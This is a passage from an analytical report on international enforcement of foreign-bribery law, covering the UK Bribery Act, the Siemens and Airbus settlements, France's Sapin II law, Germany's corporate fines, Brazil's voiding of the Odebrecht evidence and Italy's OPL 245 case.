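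Mark Pieth, who chaired the group at the time, said in January 2026 that its pressure had forced Britain to reverse a politically motivated decision to drop a bribery case, according to the Global Anticorruption Blog's *Transcript and Summary of Webinar on Challenges Facing the OECD Antibribery Convention*. This does not fit the Saudi investigation, which prompted the pressure but stayed closed. The pressure did change the law for later cases.

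The Act took effect on 1 July 2011, after ministers delayed it to prepare guidance for companies. The Working Group had adopted its follow-up to the repeat review on 23 May (OECD, *Follow-Up Report on the Implementation of the Phase 2bis Recommendations*, 2011).

### The failure-to-prevent offence

Section 7 of the Act removes the need to identify a directing mind. A company commits the offence if a person "associated" with it bribes someone, intending to win business or a business advantage for the company. An associated person is anyone who performs services for the company, which can include an employee, an agent or a subsidiary. Prosecutors must prove that the bribery took place, but they need not convict the briber first or show that any director knew about it.

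A company can defend itself by proving, on the balance of probabilities, that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery, such as risk assessments, checks on agents and staff training. If convicted, it faces an unlimited fine. Directors' ignorance of an agent's payments protected the company under the old law, but under section 7 it may suggest that the company's controls were poor.

The offence applies to any company formed in the United Kingdom and to foreign companies that carry on even part of their business there, wherever the bribery takes place. A French manufacturer with a sales office in London could face prosecution in England over a bribe its agent paid in Kenya, even if the London office had no part in the deal. Under the government's guidance, a London stock-market listing or a British subsidiary is not enough by itself, so the test differs from the FCPA's.

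Section 7 only partly solves the problem of the parent company in the invented harbour case. The parent could be liable if the subsidiary was acting for it and paid the bribe to benefit it. The guidance suggests that the parent would not be liable if the subsidiary bribed to win its own contract and the parent only received a dividend.

The Act also makes bribing a foreign public official a separate offence. The consent of the official's superiors does not excuse the bribe, because only written law can permit the payment. The Act also prohibits small facilitation payments, which the Convention allows. Prosecutions under the Act need the consent of the director of the prosecuting agency instead of the attorney general, a change the Working Group had sought. But the Act does not mention Article 5 and would not have prevented Wardle's decision.

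In 2008 ministers proposed giving the attorney general an express power to stop SFO investigations on national security grounds, but the proposal never became law.

### Cases since 2011

The first cases under section 7 took several years to appear, partly because the offence does not cover conduct from before it came into force. Britain introduced deferred prosecution agreements in 2014, and most of the largest penalties have since come from these agreements or guilty pleas.

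| Company | Date | Outcome | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bank | November 2015 | Deferred prosecution | $32 million |
| Sweett Group | February 2016 | Guilty plea | £2.25 million |
| Rolls-Royce | January 2017 | Deferred prosecution | £497 million |
| Petrofac | October 2021 | Guilty plea | £77 million |
| Glencore Energy UK | November 2022 | Guilty plea | £281 million |

All five cases included section 7 offences, though Rolls-Royce and Glencore also faced other charges. The SFO's share of the 2020 Airbus settlement was larger than any of these amounts. Because companies rarely contest the charge, courts have said little about which procedures are adequate. A jury rejected the adequate procedures defence in 2018, but that case involved a small company and bribery within Britain.

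The SFO has been much less successful against individuals. It dropped its investigation of individuals in the Rolls-Royce case, and juries acquitted the executives it prosecuted after two smaller corporate settlements. In 2021 and 2022 the Court of Appeal quashed three convictions over oil contracts in Iraq because the SFO had withheld documents from the defence. Section 7 makes it easier to punish a company, but a prosecutor still has to prove what a particular manager knew and intended.

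The old law was still causing problems years later in another Saudi defence case. GPT, a British subsidiary of Airbus, pleaded guilty in 2021 to corruption over a communications contract for the Saudi National Guard. The conduct predated the Bribery Act, so the SFO had needed the attorney general's consent to bring charges. In 2024 a jury acquitted two men of corruption over the payments, after their lawyers argued that the British and Saudi governments had approved them.

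Parliament later widened corporate liability. Since December 2023, a company can be guilty of bribery itself, as well as of failing to prevent it, if a senior manager commits the offence while acting within their authority. In September 2025, it also became an offence for large organisations to fail to prevent fraud.

Britain also responded to the American retreat. In March 2025 the SFO formed an anti-corruption taskforce with prosecutors from France and Switzerland. A month later it said it would normally invite companies to negotiate a deferred prosecution agreement if they reported themselves promptly and co-operated fully. It also charged the insurance broker United Insurance Brokers with failing to prevent the bribery of officials in Ecuador. In October 2026 Britain was considering further incentives for reporting bribery, according to Morrison Foerster. These steps show a willingness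 to do more, but they have not yet produced more completed cases.

Australia adopted the British model in September 2024, with an offence limited to bribery of foreign officials. A company is liable if an associate bribes an official for the company's profit or gain, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Australian law expressly treats a subsidiary as an associate, so prosecutors need not show that it was performing services for its parent. They must still prove that the bribe was for the parent's profit or gain. The maximum fine can reach 10 per cent of the company's annual turnover if the court cannot determine the benefit from the offence.

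## Siemens and Airbus: home states settling jointly with foreign prosecutors

BAE paid most of its penalty to the United States, although its home state had investigated first. In the case of the German engineering group Siemens, the home state collected slightly more than half of the money. German prosecutors opened that case and settled it in December 2008, on the same day as the American authorities. In the 2020 Airbus settlement, France, the company's main base, took the largest share.

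### How Siemens paid its bribes

Siemens ran "cash desks" where employees could collect large sums, which some carried across borders in suitcases. Managers approved payments on sticky notes that staff later removed, so the files did not show who had authorised them. The company also kept off-the-books accounts and hired "business consultants" who passed money to officials. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Transcript of Press Conference Announcing Siemens AG and Three Subsidiaries Plead Guilty* (2008), Siemens also recorded some profits as liabilities and later used these hidden reserves to pay bribes.

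The American authorities gave different totals for Siemens's bribes. The SEC (2008) counted at least 4,283 bribes worth about $1.4 billion between March 2001 and September 2007. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Siemens AG and Three Subsidiaries Plead Guilty to Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (2008) puts suspicious payments at $1.36 billion, but describes only $805.5 million of that as intended at least partly for foreign officials. The purpose of the rest was unknown. The lower figure is safer because it comes from the criminal case, in which Siemens pleaded guilty, while the company neither admitted nor denied the SEC's allegations.

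The bribes were small compared with the contracts. In Argentina, Siemens paid about $31 million in bribes over a $1 billion national identity card project. In Venezuela, it paid at least $18.8 million over two city rail systems worth $340 million. The proportion was highest in Bangladesh, where $5.3 million in bribes helped win a $40 million mobile phone project.

### What Munich and Washington each contributed

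Munich prosecutors began investigating Siemens in 2005 and the American investigations followed in 2006, according to Institutional Investor's *Head of Investor Relations*. Siemens disclosed possible violations to the Justice Department only after the Munich prosecutors searched its offices and employees' homes in November 2006. The United States had jurisdiction because Siemens had listed its shares in New York in 2001.

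The searches gave investigators evidence that a foreign authority could not have seized. Munich prosecutors then shared information with the Americans under the Convention's rules on legal assistance, which the U.S. Department of Justice credited with making the close co-operation possible. The prospect of a much larger fine from the American authorities probably explains much of the company's effort to investigate itself, for which its lawyers billed about 1.5 million hours. Siemens also offered an amnesty to lower-level employees, which the SEC called essential to establishing the facts.

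| Date | Authority | Fine | Surrendered profits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | Munich prosecutors, on the telecoms division | €1 million | €200 million | about $287 million |
| December 2008 | Munich prosecutors, on other divisions | €250,000 | €394.75 million | about $569 million |
| December 2008 | US Justice Department | $450 million | None | $450 million |
| December 2008 | SEC | None | $350 million | $350 million |

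Germany received about $856 million from Siemens, and the United States received $800 million. Fines made up 56 per cent of the American total but only 0.2 per cent of the German one. Germany recovered what Siemens had gained, and the United States imposed nearly all the fines.

The parent company pleaded guilty to keeping false books and having inadequate controls, but not to bribery. When a reporter asked why, Matthew Friedrich, the acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, pointed to the company's co-operation and reforms. European procurement rules probably mattered too, since a corruption conviction could have shut Siemens out of public contracts. The department accepted the company's nominee, the former German finance minister Theo Waigel, as compliance monitor for a four-year term.

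### Why German fines were so small

Germany is one of the parties where a company cannot commit a crime, because criminal punishment there requires personal guilt, meaning the ability to recognise that an act is wrong and choose otherwise. Prosecutors therefore use the Act on Regulatory Offences, which also covers minor infractions. Under section 30, they can seek a fine against a company if one of its managers commits a crime or a regulatory offence, such as failing to supervise staff. The Munich settlement of 2008 was based on such a failure.

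German law sets a low cap on the fine itself, which was €1 million when Siemens settled and is now €10 million for intentional crimes and €5 million for negligent ones. The law firm Skadden's *Germany Set To Quadruple Maximum Corporate Fines And Codify Statutory Sentencing Criteria* (2026) describes how prosecutors get around the cap by also confiscating the proceeds, with no upper limit. In a 2018 emissions case, a carmaker paid €1 billion, of which only €5 million was a fine. Skadden compares calculating the confiscated amount to a negotiation between the company's lawyers and the prosecution.

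Confiscation alone is a weak deterrent because companies do not expect to be caught every time. Suppose a bribe would bring a profit of €100 million and has a one in four chance of being detected. If caught, the company would lose the profit and pay at most €10 million more, so its expected loss is at most €27.5 million. Legal costs and damage to its reputation would add to that loss, but they would have to be very large to make the bribe unprofitable.

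Germany has punished far more individuals than companies for foreign bribery. The Working Group pointed out this imbalance in the OECD's *Germany's strong anti-bribery enforcement against individuals needs to be matched by comparably* (2018). German prosecutors must generally pursue individuals when they have enough evidence, but they can choose whether to seek a fine against a company. The OECD's *Germany Phase 4 follow-up report* concluded that the lack of company cases had "demonstrated the limits" of administrative liability.

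Angela Merkel's last government drafted a separate law on corporate sanctions, but parliament never passed it. The Working Group was therefore still waiting for a reform in March 2025, when Germany's parties were negotiating a new coalition. It asked for a report that June on what the coalition agreement would mean for corporate liability, according to the OECD (2025).

A year later the government proposed raising the maximum fines to €40 million and €20 million. Its bill would also require authorities to consider a company's compliance measures and its efforts to uncover the offence when setting a fine. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Strafrechts* (2026), the text of the bill, presents it mainly as a way to implement a European Union directive on environmental crime. Skadden notes that the government also cited the Working Group's calls for reform. As with Spain's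 whistleblower law, a European deadline seems to have prompted the government to act after years of peer review had not.

The Bundestag first debated the bill on 11 June 2026 and sent it to committee, as Pohlmann & Company's *Effectiveness becomes law* (2026) reports. It was still not law at the end of August, according to SZA's *Reform of Corporate Fines* (2026). The higher ceiling would help only a little in large cases. In the example above, it would raise the expected loss from €27.5 million to €35 million, well short of the €100 million at stake.

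### France before 2016

France enforced the Convention much less than Germany did. In its 2012 Phase 3 review, the Working Group counted 33 proceedings and five convictions in twelve years. The only company convicted was the aerospace group Safran, which an appeal court acquitted in 2015. The Working Group issued a public statement of concern about France in October 2014.

American authorities meanwhile collected large sums from French companies. In 2010 the engineering firm Technip agreed to pay $338 million and the telecoms group Alcatel-Lucent $137 million. The oil company Total agreed to pay $398 million in 2013. Alstom, which made trains and power equipment, pleaded guilty in December 2014 to a scheme that involved more than $75 million in bribes in countries including Indonesia, Egypt and Saudi Arabia. It agreed to a fine of $772 million, all of it payable to the United States.

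The Alstom case caused particular anger in France because the company was selling its power business to an American competitor, General Electric. Some French politicians suspected that prosecutors had pressured Alstom to sell. Nobody has proved this, but the suspicion strengthened the argument that France should punish its own companies. A government that didn't punish foreign bribery could no longer assume that its exporters would go unpunished, because another country might fine them and keep the money.

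### The Sapin II law

France responded in December 2016 with a law known as Sapin II, after the finance minister Michel Sapin. Under the law, prosecutors pursuing bribery committed abroad no longer had to show that the act was also a crime in the host state, or wait for a complaint from a victim or the foreign government. The law also extended French jurisdiction to people and companies that do all or part of their business in France.

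Sapin II introduced a settlement for companies called the *convention judiciaire d'intérêt public*, or judicial public interest agreement. The prosecutor proposes a penalty of up to 30 per cent of the company's average annual turnover over the previous three years. The company may also have to compensate victims and accept supervision of its compliance programme for up to three years. After a public hearing, a judge approves or rejects the agreement but cannot change it. If the judge approves and the company meets the terms, the prosecution ends without a conviction.

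The same law created the French Anti-Corruption Agency. Companies with at least 500 employees and more than €100 million in turnover must assess their corruption risks, check their business partners, train staff and set up a channel for internal reports. The agency can inspect a company without suspecting it of bribery, and its sanctions committee can fine a company up to €1 million for inadequate measures. The agency also supervises the compliance programmes that companies accept in settlements. It does not prosecute bribery, which is mainly the job of the Parquet National Financier (PNF), a specialised office that began work in 2014.

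France used the new procedure in a joint foreign bribery case with the United States in June 2018. The bank Société Générale agreed to pay about $585 million over bribes in Libya, and the two countries split the money equally. France had no final conviction of a company in its first twelve years under the Convention, but by the end of 2021 it had become one of the more active enforcers against companies. The PNF and the settlement procedure both contributed to this change, so it was not due to Sapin II alone.

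### The Airbus settlement of 2020

Airbus used agents and other business partners to bribe officials and airline executives around the world from at least 2008 to 2015. In China, it paid one partner indirectly by sending the money to a Hong Kong account in the name of a company that another partner controlled. Britain's Serious Fraud Office (SFO) opened the first investigation in August 2016, according to AIN's *Airbus agrees pay 4 billion corruption charge settlement* (2020). The SFO then formed a joint investigation team with France's financial prosecutor, the PNF.

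On 31 January 2020 Airbus announced penalties of €3,598 million plus interest and costs (Airbus 2020, which gives the breakdown by authority). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Airbus Agrees to Pay over $3.9 Billion in Global Penalties* (2020) describes how the authorities divided the conduct among themselves.

| Authority | Amount | Share | Conduct covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNF (France) | €2,083 million | 58% | Bribery in China and several other countries |
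| SFO (United Kingdom) | €984 million | 27% | Bribery in Malaysia, Sri Lanka, Taiwan, Indonesia and Ghana |
| US Justice Department | €526 million | 15% | Bribery in China and elsewhere, and false filings on arms exports |

The remaining few million euros were for the US State Department. Airbus had to disclose commissions to its brokers in filings for licences to export American military technology, and it had not done so accurately. The American share therefore overstates what the United States collected for bribery.

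Airbus had no New York listing, so American jurisdiction over the bribery was narrower than in the Siemens case. It rested on emails that employees and agents had sent from the United States and on luxury travel there that they had provided to foreign officials. The U.S. Department of Justice recognised that France and Britain had stronger interests in the case and took their chosen outcomes into account. This was a considerable change from the Alstom case five years earlier, and it was possible because France and Britain had reached settlements of their own.

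Each country used its own form of settlement. Britain's was a three-year deferred prosecution agreement covering five counts of failing to prevent bribery. Willkie's *Airbus finalizes the largest global bribery settlement in history* (2020) reports that the British payment consisted of about €586 million in surrendered profits, €398 million in fines and €7 million for the SFO's costs. In France, about half of the payment was a penalty on top of surrendered profits. Both countries therefore punished Airbus much more heavily than Germany had punished Siemens.

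Airbus also shows that a company's home state can be hard to identify. The company has its operational headquarters in Toulouse, large factories in several countries and its legal seat in the Netherlands. An incorporation test would have made the Netherlands the home state, but the Dutch authorities took no part in the settlement. France and Britain acted because they had the evidence, the legal tools and a large part of the company's business.

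### Avoiding double punishment

Most legal systems forbid trying someone twice for the same offence, but the rule usually applies only within one country or a group of countries that recognise one another's judgments. In 2018, France's highest court confirmed that French courts could convict the oil trader Vitol over kickbacks to Iraq, even though the company had already pleaded guilty in New York.

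Joint settlements deal with this by dividing the case or the money. France and Britain mainly divided the Airbus conduct by country. In calculating how much Siemens should surrender, the SEC left out profits that Munich prosecutors had already counted, so the two authorities could confiscate different parts of the gains.

A third method is to credit one country's penalty against another's. The French and American settlements with Airbus both covered bribery in China. The Justice Department set its bribery penalty at about $2.1 billion but credited about $1.8 billion of what Airbus was paying to France, which left about $294 million for the United States. Prosecutors had discretion over whether to grant this credit, so a company that settles with one country first risks paying again in another.

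Joint settlements also help prosecutors. NYU's *How are non-trial enforcement mechanisms facilitating the resolution of foreign bribery cases?* explains that companies cannot then exploit differences between authorities by rushing to settle in the most lenient country.

A French blocking law of 1968 makes it a crime to send commercial or technical information abroad for use in foreign proceedings, except through channels provided by a treaty or international agreement. A French company could therefore commit an offence at home by answering an American prosecutor directly, or lose credit for co-operating if it refuses.

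The usual solution is to send the evidence through the home state's prosecutors, who can check it and pass it on as legal assistance. The Franco-British team gave the SFO this route in the Airbus case. The French Anti-Corruption Agency can also oversee what a French company reports to a foreign authority about its compliance programme. It supervised Airbus's programme after the settlement, and the Americans did not appoint their own monitor. A blocking law therefore gives the home state a central role when its prosecutors are willing to co-operate, although it can shield a company if the state does nothing.

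### The 31 joint resolutions since 2008

The OECD's 2026 study *Sanctioning foreign bribery through multijurisdictional resolutions* found 31 co-ordinated cases between December 2008, when Siemens settled, and March 2026. In each case, at least one party to the Convention acted against a company in co-ordination with another jurisdiction over the same or a related scheme. Twelve jurisdictions concluded 114 resolutions with at least 74 companies, for a total of more than $33.7 billion in 2024 dollars. All but one of the resolutions were non-trial.

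Authorities settled at about the same time in 21 cases. In the other ten they acted at different times but took account of one another's penalties, according to a summary of the study, the Anti-Corruption Portal's *Co-ordinated Sanctioning in Foreign Bribery Cases*. The summary also gives each country's share of the 114 resolutions:

| Country | Share of resolutions |
|---|---|
| United States | 58% |
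| Brazil | 15% |
| United Kingdom | 7% |
| Switzerland | 6% |
| France | 4% |
| Seven others together | about 10% |

States whose officials took the bribes have become much more involved. Since 2019 nearly 86 per cent of the cases have included at least one of them, and the OECD estimates that joint resolutions have allocated $12.6 billion to such states, or 37 per cent of the total. Every such state that co-operated with the investigations received compensation or recovered money in some other way. The Convention itself gives these states no reason to share evidence, but the prospect of recovering money does.

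The $12.6 billion is an estimate of the amounts allocated, which may be more than companies have paid. Some of it went to states that were both home and host, as Brazil was in the settlement with the construction group Odebrecht. The figure therefore doesn't show how much money reached poorer countries whose officials took bribes from foreign companies. A host state whose leaders took bribes and refused to co-operate could well receive nothing, although its people may have suffered most.

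The United States took part in all 31 cases in the study. Other countries have become better at joining American cases, but they completed no qualifying cases among themselves in this period. The American pause of 2025 therefore threatens joint cases too. Without the prospect of an American prosecution, companies have less reason to disclose bribery, and home states have less reason to act before the United States does.

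### The taskforce of 2025

British, French and Swiss prosecutors formed their taskforce in March 2025, less than six weeks after President Trump's order. One of its founders said it was "in no way a reaction to" the pause, but Mondaq (2025) thought the timing and the absence of the Americans suggested otherwise. Both accounts may be partly true. According to the Serious Fraud Office, the head of the PNF described the taskforce as the product of ten years of operational co-operation. The three countries had much more reason to formalise that co-operation once the United States had stepped back.

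The founding statement, the Serious Fraud Office's *International Anti-Corruption Prosecutorial Taskforce* (2025), sets up one group for the agency heads to exchange strategy and another to propose co-operation on cases. Other agencies may join if the founders agree. The taskforce has no budget or legal powers of its own, so prosecutors still need legal assistance or a joint investigation team to exchange evidence formally.

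The taskforce's public activity has been modest. At a UN anti-corruption conference in Doha in December 2025, representatives of the three agencies discussed sharing intelligence and co-ordinating settlements, according to the Basel Institute on Governance's *Stepping up the fight against foreign bribery (CoSP11 special event)*. In May 2026 the agencies brought more than 100 investigators and prosecutors to London for two days of talks on detecting cases, prosecuting companies and recovering assets, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *International Conference on Economic Crime* (2026). The taskforce does not appear to have announced a joint settlement by then. This is weak evidence of failure, since the Airbus case took more than three years, but the taskforce has yet to show that it can replace any American enforcement.

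The three members also differ in the penalties they can impose on companies. Britain can impose unlimited fines and France can base penalties on turnover, but Switzerland caps corporate fines at 5 million francs and, like Germany, relies on confiscation for larger sums. In June 2025 the Working Group sent a mission to Bern to press for a higher maximum fine and protection for private-sector whistleblowers, according to the OECD.

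### Whether companies buy their way out

Critics object that shareholders pay for these settlements while the managers responsible for the bribery go free. The French agreement with Airbus involved no conviction, so the company could keep bidding for public contracts. A settlement also does not guarantee better conduct. ABB had resolved American bribery cases in 2004 and 2010 before it settled again in 2022.

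Some penalties are substantial, however. Airbus's payment was about 5 per cent of its annual revenue and pushed the company into a loss for 2019. But the size varies widely. Mondaq's *OECD report highlights use of non-trial resolutions to combat foreign bribery cases* describes an earlier OECD study in which sanctions ranged from $1 to $3.2 billion. That study also found that settlements accounted for about 95 per cent of the nearly $15 billion that companies had paid, and that in some countries they had been the only way to hold a company liable.

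Without settlements, countries have usually done very little enforcement against companies. France relied on trials for its first sixteen years in the Convention and won almost no convictions, while its companies settled in the United States. A trial would test the evidence better and might produce a heavier sentence, but a large company can contest every document. Prosecutors who settle can get the company to collect much of the evidence itself. They then depend on the company's account, which may leave out the people who commissioned the investigation.

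The objection is stronger when it comes to individuals. When reporters asked in 2008 why no Siemens executives faced American charges, Friedrich said only that the investigation was continuing. Three years later, American prosecutors charged eight former executives and agents over the Argentine contract, and two eventually pleaded guilty. A Munich court had already convicted Reinhard Siekaczek, a manager who ran slush funds in the telecoms division, and given him a two-year suspended sentence with a €108,000 fine.

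The company and its managers have opposite interests. The company benefits from admitting facts quickly in a settlement, but the managers are not party to it and may dispute its version of events at trial, as the acquitted British executives did. Even when managers try to settle too, a judge can refuse. In 2021 a Paris judge approved an agreement with the Bolloré group over bribery in Togo, but rejected guilty pleas from its chairman, Vincent Bolloré, and two other executives because she considered fines too lenient.

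Germany's record suggests that countries can punish individuals in large numbers, although many of its cases ended in conditional payments rather than convictions. Giving up settlements would not make it easier to prove what a manager knew, so it would be more useful to require companies to hand over evidence about named employees before receiving any reduction in their penalties, and to give prosecutors enough staff to pursue those employees after the company has paid.

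## Brazil and Italy: cases undone and prosecutors under pressure

A settlement closes the case against a company, but prosecutors may still need evidence from the settlement for other trials. In Brazil, a Supreme Court justice declared much of the evidence from the construction group Odebrecht's settlement unusable seven years after the company had settled. In Italy, prosecutors lost a major case against the oil companies Eni and Shell, and lower courts then convicted two of the prosecutors of withholding evidence. Italy's highest court cleared both prosecutors in June 2026.

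### Odebrecht's bribery department

Odebrecht had a department whose job was to pay bribes. Between 2001 and 2016 the company paid about $788 million in bribes over more than 100 projects in 12 countries, according to Transparency International's *Odebrecht bribery scandal*. Ten were in Latin America, and the others were Angola and Mozambique. Staff communicated through a private system called Drousys and processed and recorded the payments in another, MyWebDay. The files covered intermediaries, offshore companies and recipients, some of them under codenames.

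Brazilian investigators reached Odebrecht through Operation Car Wash, which began in 2014 as a money-laundering inquiry and uncovered bribery around the state oil company, Petrobras. Most of what Brazil knows about its companies' bribery abroad also comes from Car Wash. The OECD's *Phase 4 evaluation of Brazil* (2023) counted 56 new foreign bribery allegations, 43 of them linked to companies implicated in Car Wash.

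In December 2016 Odebrecht and its petrochemical subsidiary Braskem agreed to pay at least $3.5 billion in a joint settlement with Brazil, the United States and Switzerland. Brazil was to receive 80 per cent of the principal fine and the other two countries 10 per cent each. The Brazilian part was a leniency agreement, in which a company co-operates and hands over evidence in return for a lighter penalty. In 2018 Odebrecht signed a second leniency agreement, with the attorney general's office and the comptroller general's office (CGU), a ministry that enforces Brazil's corporate liability law.

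Under the two agreements, Odebrecht agreed to pay about $2.5 billion in fines in Brazil. Only about $10 million of that, or 0.4 per cent, was reportedly for bribing foreign officials. Odebrecht also had to seek settlements with 11 other countries where it had paid bribes. It says it has reached six, but Mozambique's prosecutor general denies that his country is one of them, according to Transparency International – Brazil's *Briefing Paper on Brazil's Implementation of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention* (2026).

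### Misconduct in the Car Wash investigation

In 2019 Brazilian media published hacked private messages between Car Wash prosecutors and Sergio Moro, the judge in many of the cases. According to the OECD, the messages showed that the judge and the prosecutors had acted with political bias in cases against several national politicians, including former president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who returned to office in 2023.

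The Supreme Court found that the judge had breached his duty of impartiality and annulled several convictions. In Brazil such a finding applies retroactively and can void an entire proceeding. The authorities also stopped using task forces like Car Wash, and Congress passed a law against abuse of authority by judges and prosecutors.

### The ruling of September 2023

On 6 September 2023 Justice José Antonio Dias Toffoli, acting alone, went much further: he barred any use of evidence from Odebrecht's 2016 leniency agreement in other proceedings and told courts to review the cases that relied on it. His main ground was that prosecutors had obtained the files from abroad without going through the Justice Ministry department that handles such requests. Transparency International – Brazil replies that the department later found evidence of formal requests.

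A 2024 survey found that at least 115 Car Wash targets had used Toffoli's rulings to undo investigations, trials or convictions. In May 2024 he voided the evidence against Marcelo Odebrecht, the company's former chief executive, whom a court had convicted in 2016. Another court had to return R$26.5 million (about $5 million) to a former Petrobras manager convicted of taking bribes. Brazil had recovered the money from Switzerland.

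Defendants in other countries also applied to Toffoli. Transparency International – Brazil lists 28 people and companies facing cases in eight jurisdictions who obtained rulings from him. Eighteen were in Panama and Peru, including three former presidents. A Brazilian ruling does not bind Peruvian or Panamanian courts, but Toffoli often also barred Brazilian officials from assisting foreign investigators. Since many witnesses are in Brazil, this could weaken a case even where the local court still accepted the files.

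Peruvian prosecutors kept using the evidence. Brazil suspended legal co-operation with them on Odebrecht in May 2025 and made the suspension permanent in September. In August 2026 Toffoli voided the evidence that Brazil had sent to Peru about Alejandro Toledo, another former president. Toledo was already serving a 20-year sentence over bribes from Odebrecht (Gullino 2026, *Toffoli anula provas da Odebrecht contra mais um ex-presidente do Peru*). The ruling did not take immediate effect in Peru, according to Vega Lavado (2026), in *Alejandro Toledo*.

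Brazil's prosecutor general, São Paulo prosecutors and an association of prosecutors appealed against the 2023 ruling, but the full Supreme Court had heard none of the appeals by March 2026. In September, Transparency International was still asking the OECD to press the court, Freitas reported in *Transparência Internacional tenta reverter anulação de provas da Odebrecht* (2026). By early December the court had made final an order to preserve the hacked messages, according to Justiça em Foco's *STF torna definitiva determinação para preservar provas da Operação Spoofing* (2026), so defendants can still search them for signs of misconduct.

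### The renegotiated fines

A separate lawsuit threatened the leniency agreements. Three political parties asked the Supreme Court to annul all those signed before August 2020, arguing that the authorities had coerced the companies. The companies denied being coerced. Another justice, André Mendonça, ordered the government to renegotiate, and the CGU made each company confirm that it had not been coerced and would not contest the facts. The court approved the new terms in August 2025.

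Three of the agreements covered foreign bribery. Transparency International – Brazil gives these figures for them, which exclude Odebrecht's separate 2016 agreement with federal prosecutors:

| Company | Original sanction | Paid by February 2026 | Debt with interest, May 2024 | Debt after discounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odebrecht | R$2.73 billion | R$178 million (6.5%) | R$4.00 billion | R$2.00 billion |
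| OAS | R$1.93 billion | R$6.3 million (0.3%) | R$2.76 billion | R$1.38 billion |
| Engevix | R$516 million | R$6.8 million (1.3%) | R$731 million | R$365 million |

The OECD (2026) concluded in its follow-up report that the renegotiation "did not result in lower sanctions" and changed only the terms of payment. The two accounts can be reconciled. The official sanction stayed the same, but the government waived some interest and penalties and let the companies pay a large part of the debt with tax credits from past losses. A company that might never earn enough profit to use those credits gives up very little by handing them over, so for that company the new terms are close to a 50 per cent discount.

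In February 2024, Toffoli had also suspended payment of Odebrecht's R$8.5 billion fine under the 2016 agreement. According to Transparency International – Brazil, reviewers of the Inter-American Convention against Corruption, a separate treaty, criticised both that decision and the 2023 ruling.

### What the Working Group told Brazil

The Working Group adopted its Phase 4 report on Brazil five weeks after Toffoli's ruling. It praised the company settlements and the help Brazil had given other countries, but doubted that Brazil could keep up this level of enforcement. Brazil had investigated only 28 of 60 known allegations and had no final conviction of an individual.

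Brazil's only criminal trial for foreign bribery concerned an aircraft sale to the Dominican Republic. A court convicted the defendants in 2018, but an appeal court acquitted eight of the nine who appealed because the limitation period had expired. Brazilian courts recalculate this period after sentencing, based on the sentence imposed, so a lenient sentence shortens it and can turn a conviction into an acquittal.

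On Article 5, the reviewers were concerned that political bias, which had influenced law enforcement in a prominent domestic case, could also affect foreign bribery cases. They also saw what looked like retaliation against prosecutors. In 2022 a federal audit court ordered three prosecutors to repay R$2.8 million in travel costs, although its own technical staff had found nothing irregular. Prosecutors told the reviewers that they now had to be "extra careful". The Working Group made it a priority for Brazil to guard against both political bias and the use of disciplinary measures as retaliation.

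By March 2026 Brazil had fully implemented 4 of the 35 recommendations, partly implemented 15 and not implemented 16, including the one on Article 5. The OECD found the enforcement record more encouraging. Federal police had opened four new inquiries, and prosecutors had won convictions in two new trials, though both were under appeal. Brazil could not share the evidence that Toffoli had voided, but it still co-operated in other cases. Federal prosecutors reported, however, that companies had sought fewer leniency agreements since 2022 because of the legal uncertainty.

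Transparency International – Brazil had asked the Working Group to send a high-level mission. The Group instead requested an action plan and another written report in March 2027. The Group's follow-up report describes the 2023 ruling and its consequences but does not assess whether the ruling was justified.

### Two readings of the reversal

Defenders of the reversal start with the messages. They argue that a defendant whose judge is biased has not had a fair trial, even if the defendant is guilty. They add that excluding evidence prosecutors obtained improperly gives them a reason to follow the rules next time. On this view, the Supreme Court is accepting the loss of convictions in order to repair the damage that Car Wash did to the courts.

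Transparency International – Brazil says the dismantling of the best-documented transnational bribery case on record may be the most serious breach of the Convention by any party. It also argues that Toffoli had a conflict of interest, since press reports had linked him to a codename in the same Odebrecht files. The organisation is also in a dispute with Toffoli, who opened an investigation into it and had not acted on the prosecutor general's requests to close that investigation for lack of evidence.

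The fair-trial argument is strong for the cases in which the Supreme Court found bias, and new trials before other judges would have been a reasonable remedy. It is much weaker as a reason to ban all the Odebrecht evidence. A judge's hostility to a politician does not make a company's payment records false, and Odebrecht had also admitted the bribes in its American settlement. If prosecutors did use the wrong channel, the full court could have decided whether that justified excluding the evidence in every case. Instead, one justice extended his own ruling from case to case while the appeals were pending. This delay is probably the best evidence for the critics' reading.

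A reversed conviction also does not show that there was no bribe. Brazilian courts convicted Charles Finkel in 2019 and overturned the conviction in 2022, according to Morrison Foerster. In October 2026, he pleaded guilty in New York to bribing a Brazilian tax official.

Enforcement in Brazil has not stopped altogether. In the same month, the CGU signed a R$69.2 million leniency agreement with a Swiss security-printing company over payments to officials in Brazil. The Working Group's 2023 report counts OAS among the companies Brazil has sanctioned, but by early 2026 OAS had paid 0.3 per cent of what it owed. The number of sanctions can stay the same even if a state collects little of the money and voids the evidence behind them.

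### Italy's case over OPL 245

Shell and Eni, which is about one-third state-owned, acquired the rights to OPL 245, a Nigerian offshore oil block, for $1.3 billion in 2011. Milan prosecutors alleged that $1.092 billion of this was a bribe. They charged 13 defendants, including Eni's chief executive, Claudio Descalzi, and his predecessor, Paolo Scaroni, according to Maciocchi's *Eni-Nigeria, the Supreme Court puts an end to the trial*. The trial court acquitted all of them in March 2021.

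The trial prosecutors appealed, but the separate office that handled appeals dropped the case in July 2022. The prosecutor responsible had called the case an example of "neocolonialism", according to the Global Anticorruption Blog's *December 1 Online Discussion of Forthcoming Review of Italy's Compliance*. The blog describes the evidence of bribery as overwhelming, but the trial judges disagreed, and much of the prosecution's case rested on a witness with serious credibility problems. Because the appeal was dropped, no higher court reviewed the prosecution's arguments, though an acquittal is not in itself a sign of interference.

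### The prosecution of the prosecutors

The witness was Vincenzo Armanna, a former Eni manager who was also a defendant. In a secretly recorded video, he threatened to take accusations against other managers to the Milan prosecutors. The trial judges thought he meant to blackmail the company's leadership and called the prosecution's failure to file the video "incomprehensible" (Il Post, *I magistrati Fabio De Pasquale e Sergio Spadaro sono stati definitivamente assolti*, 2026).

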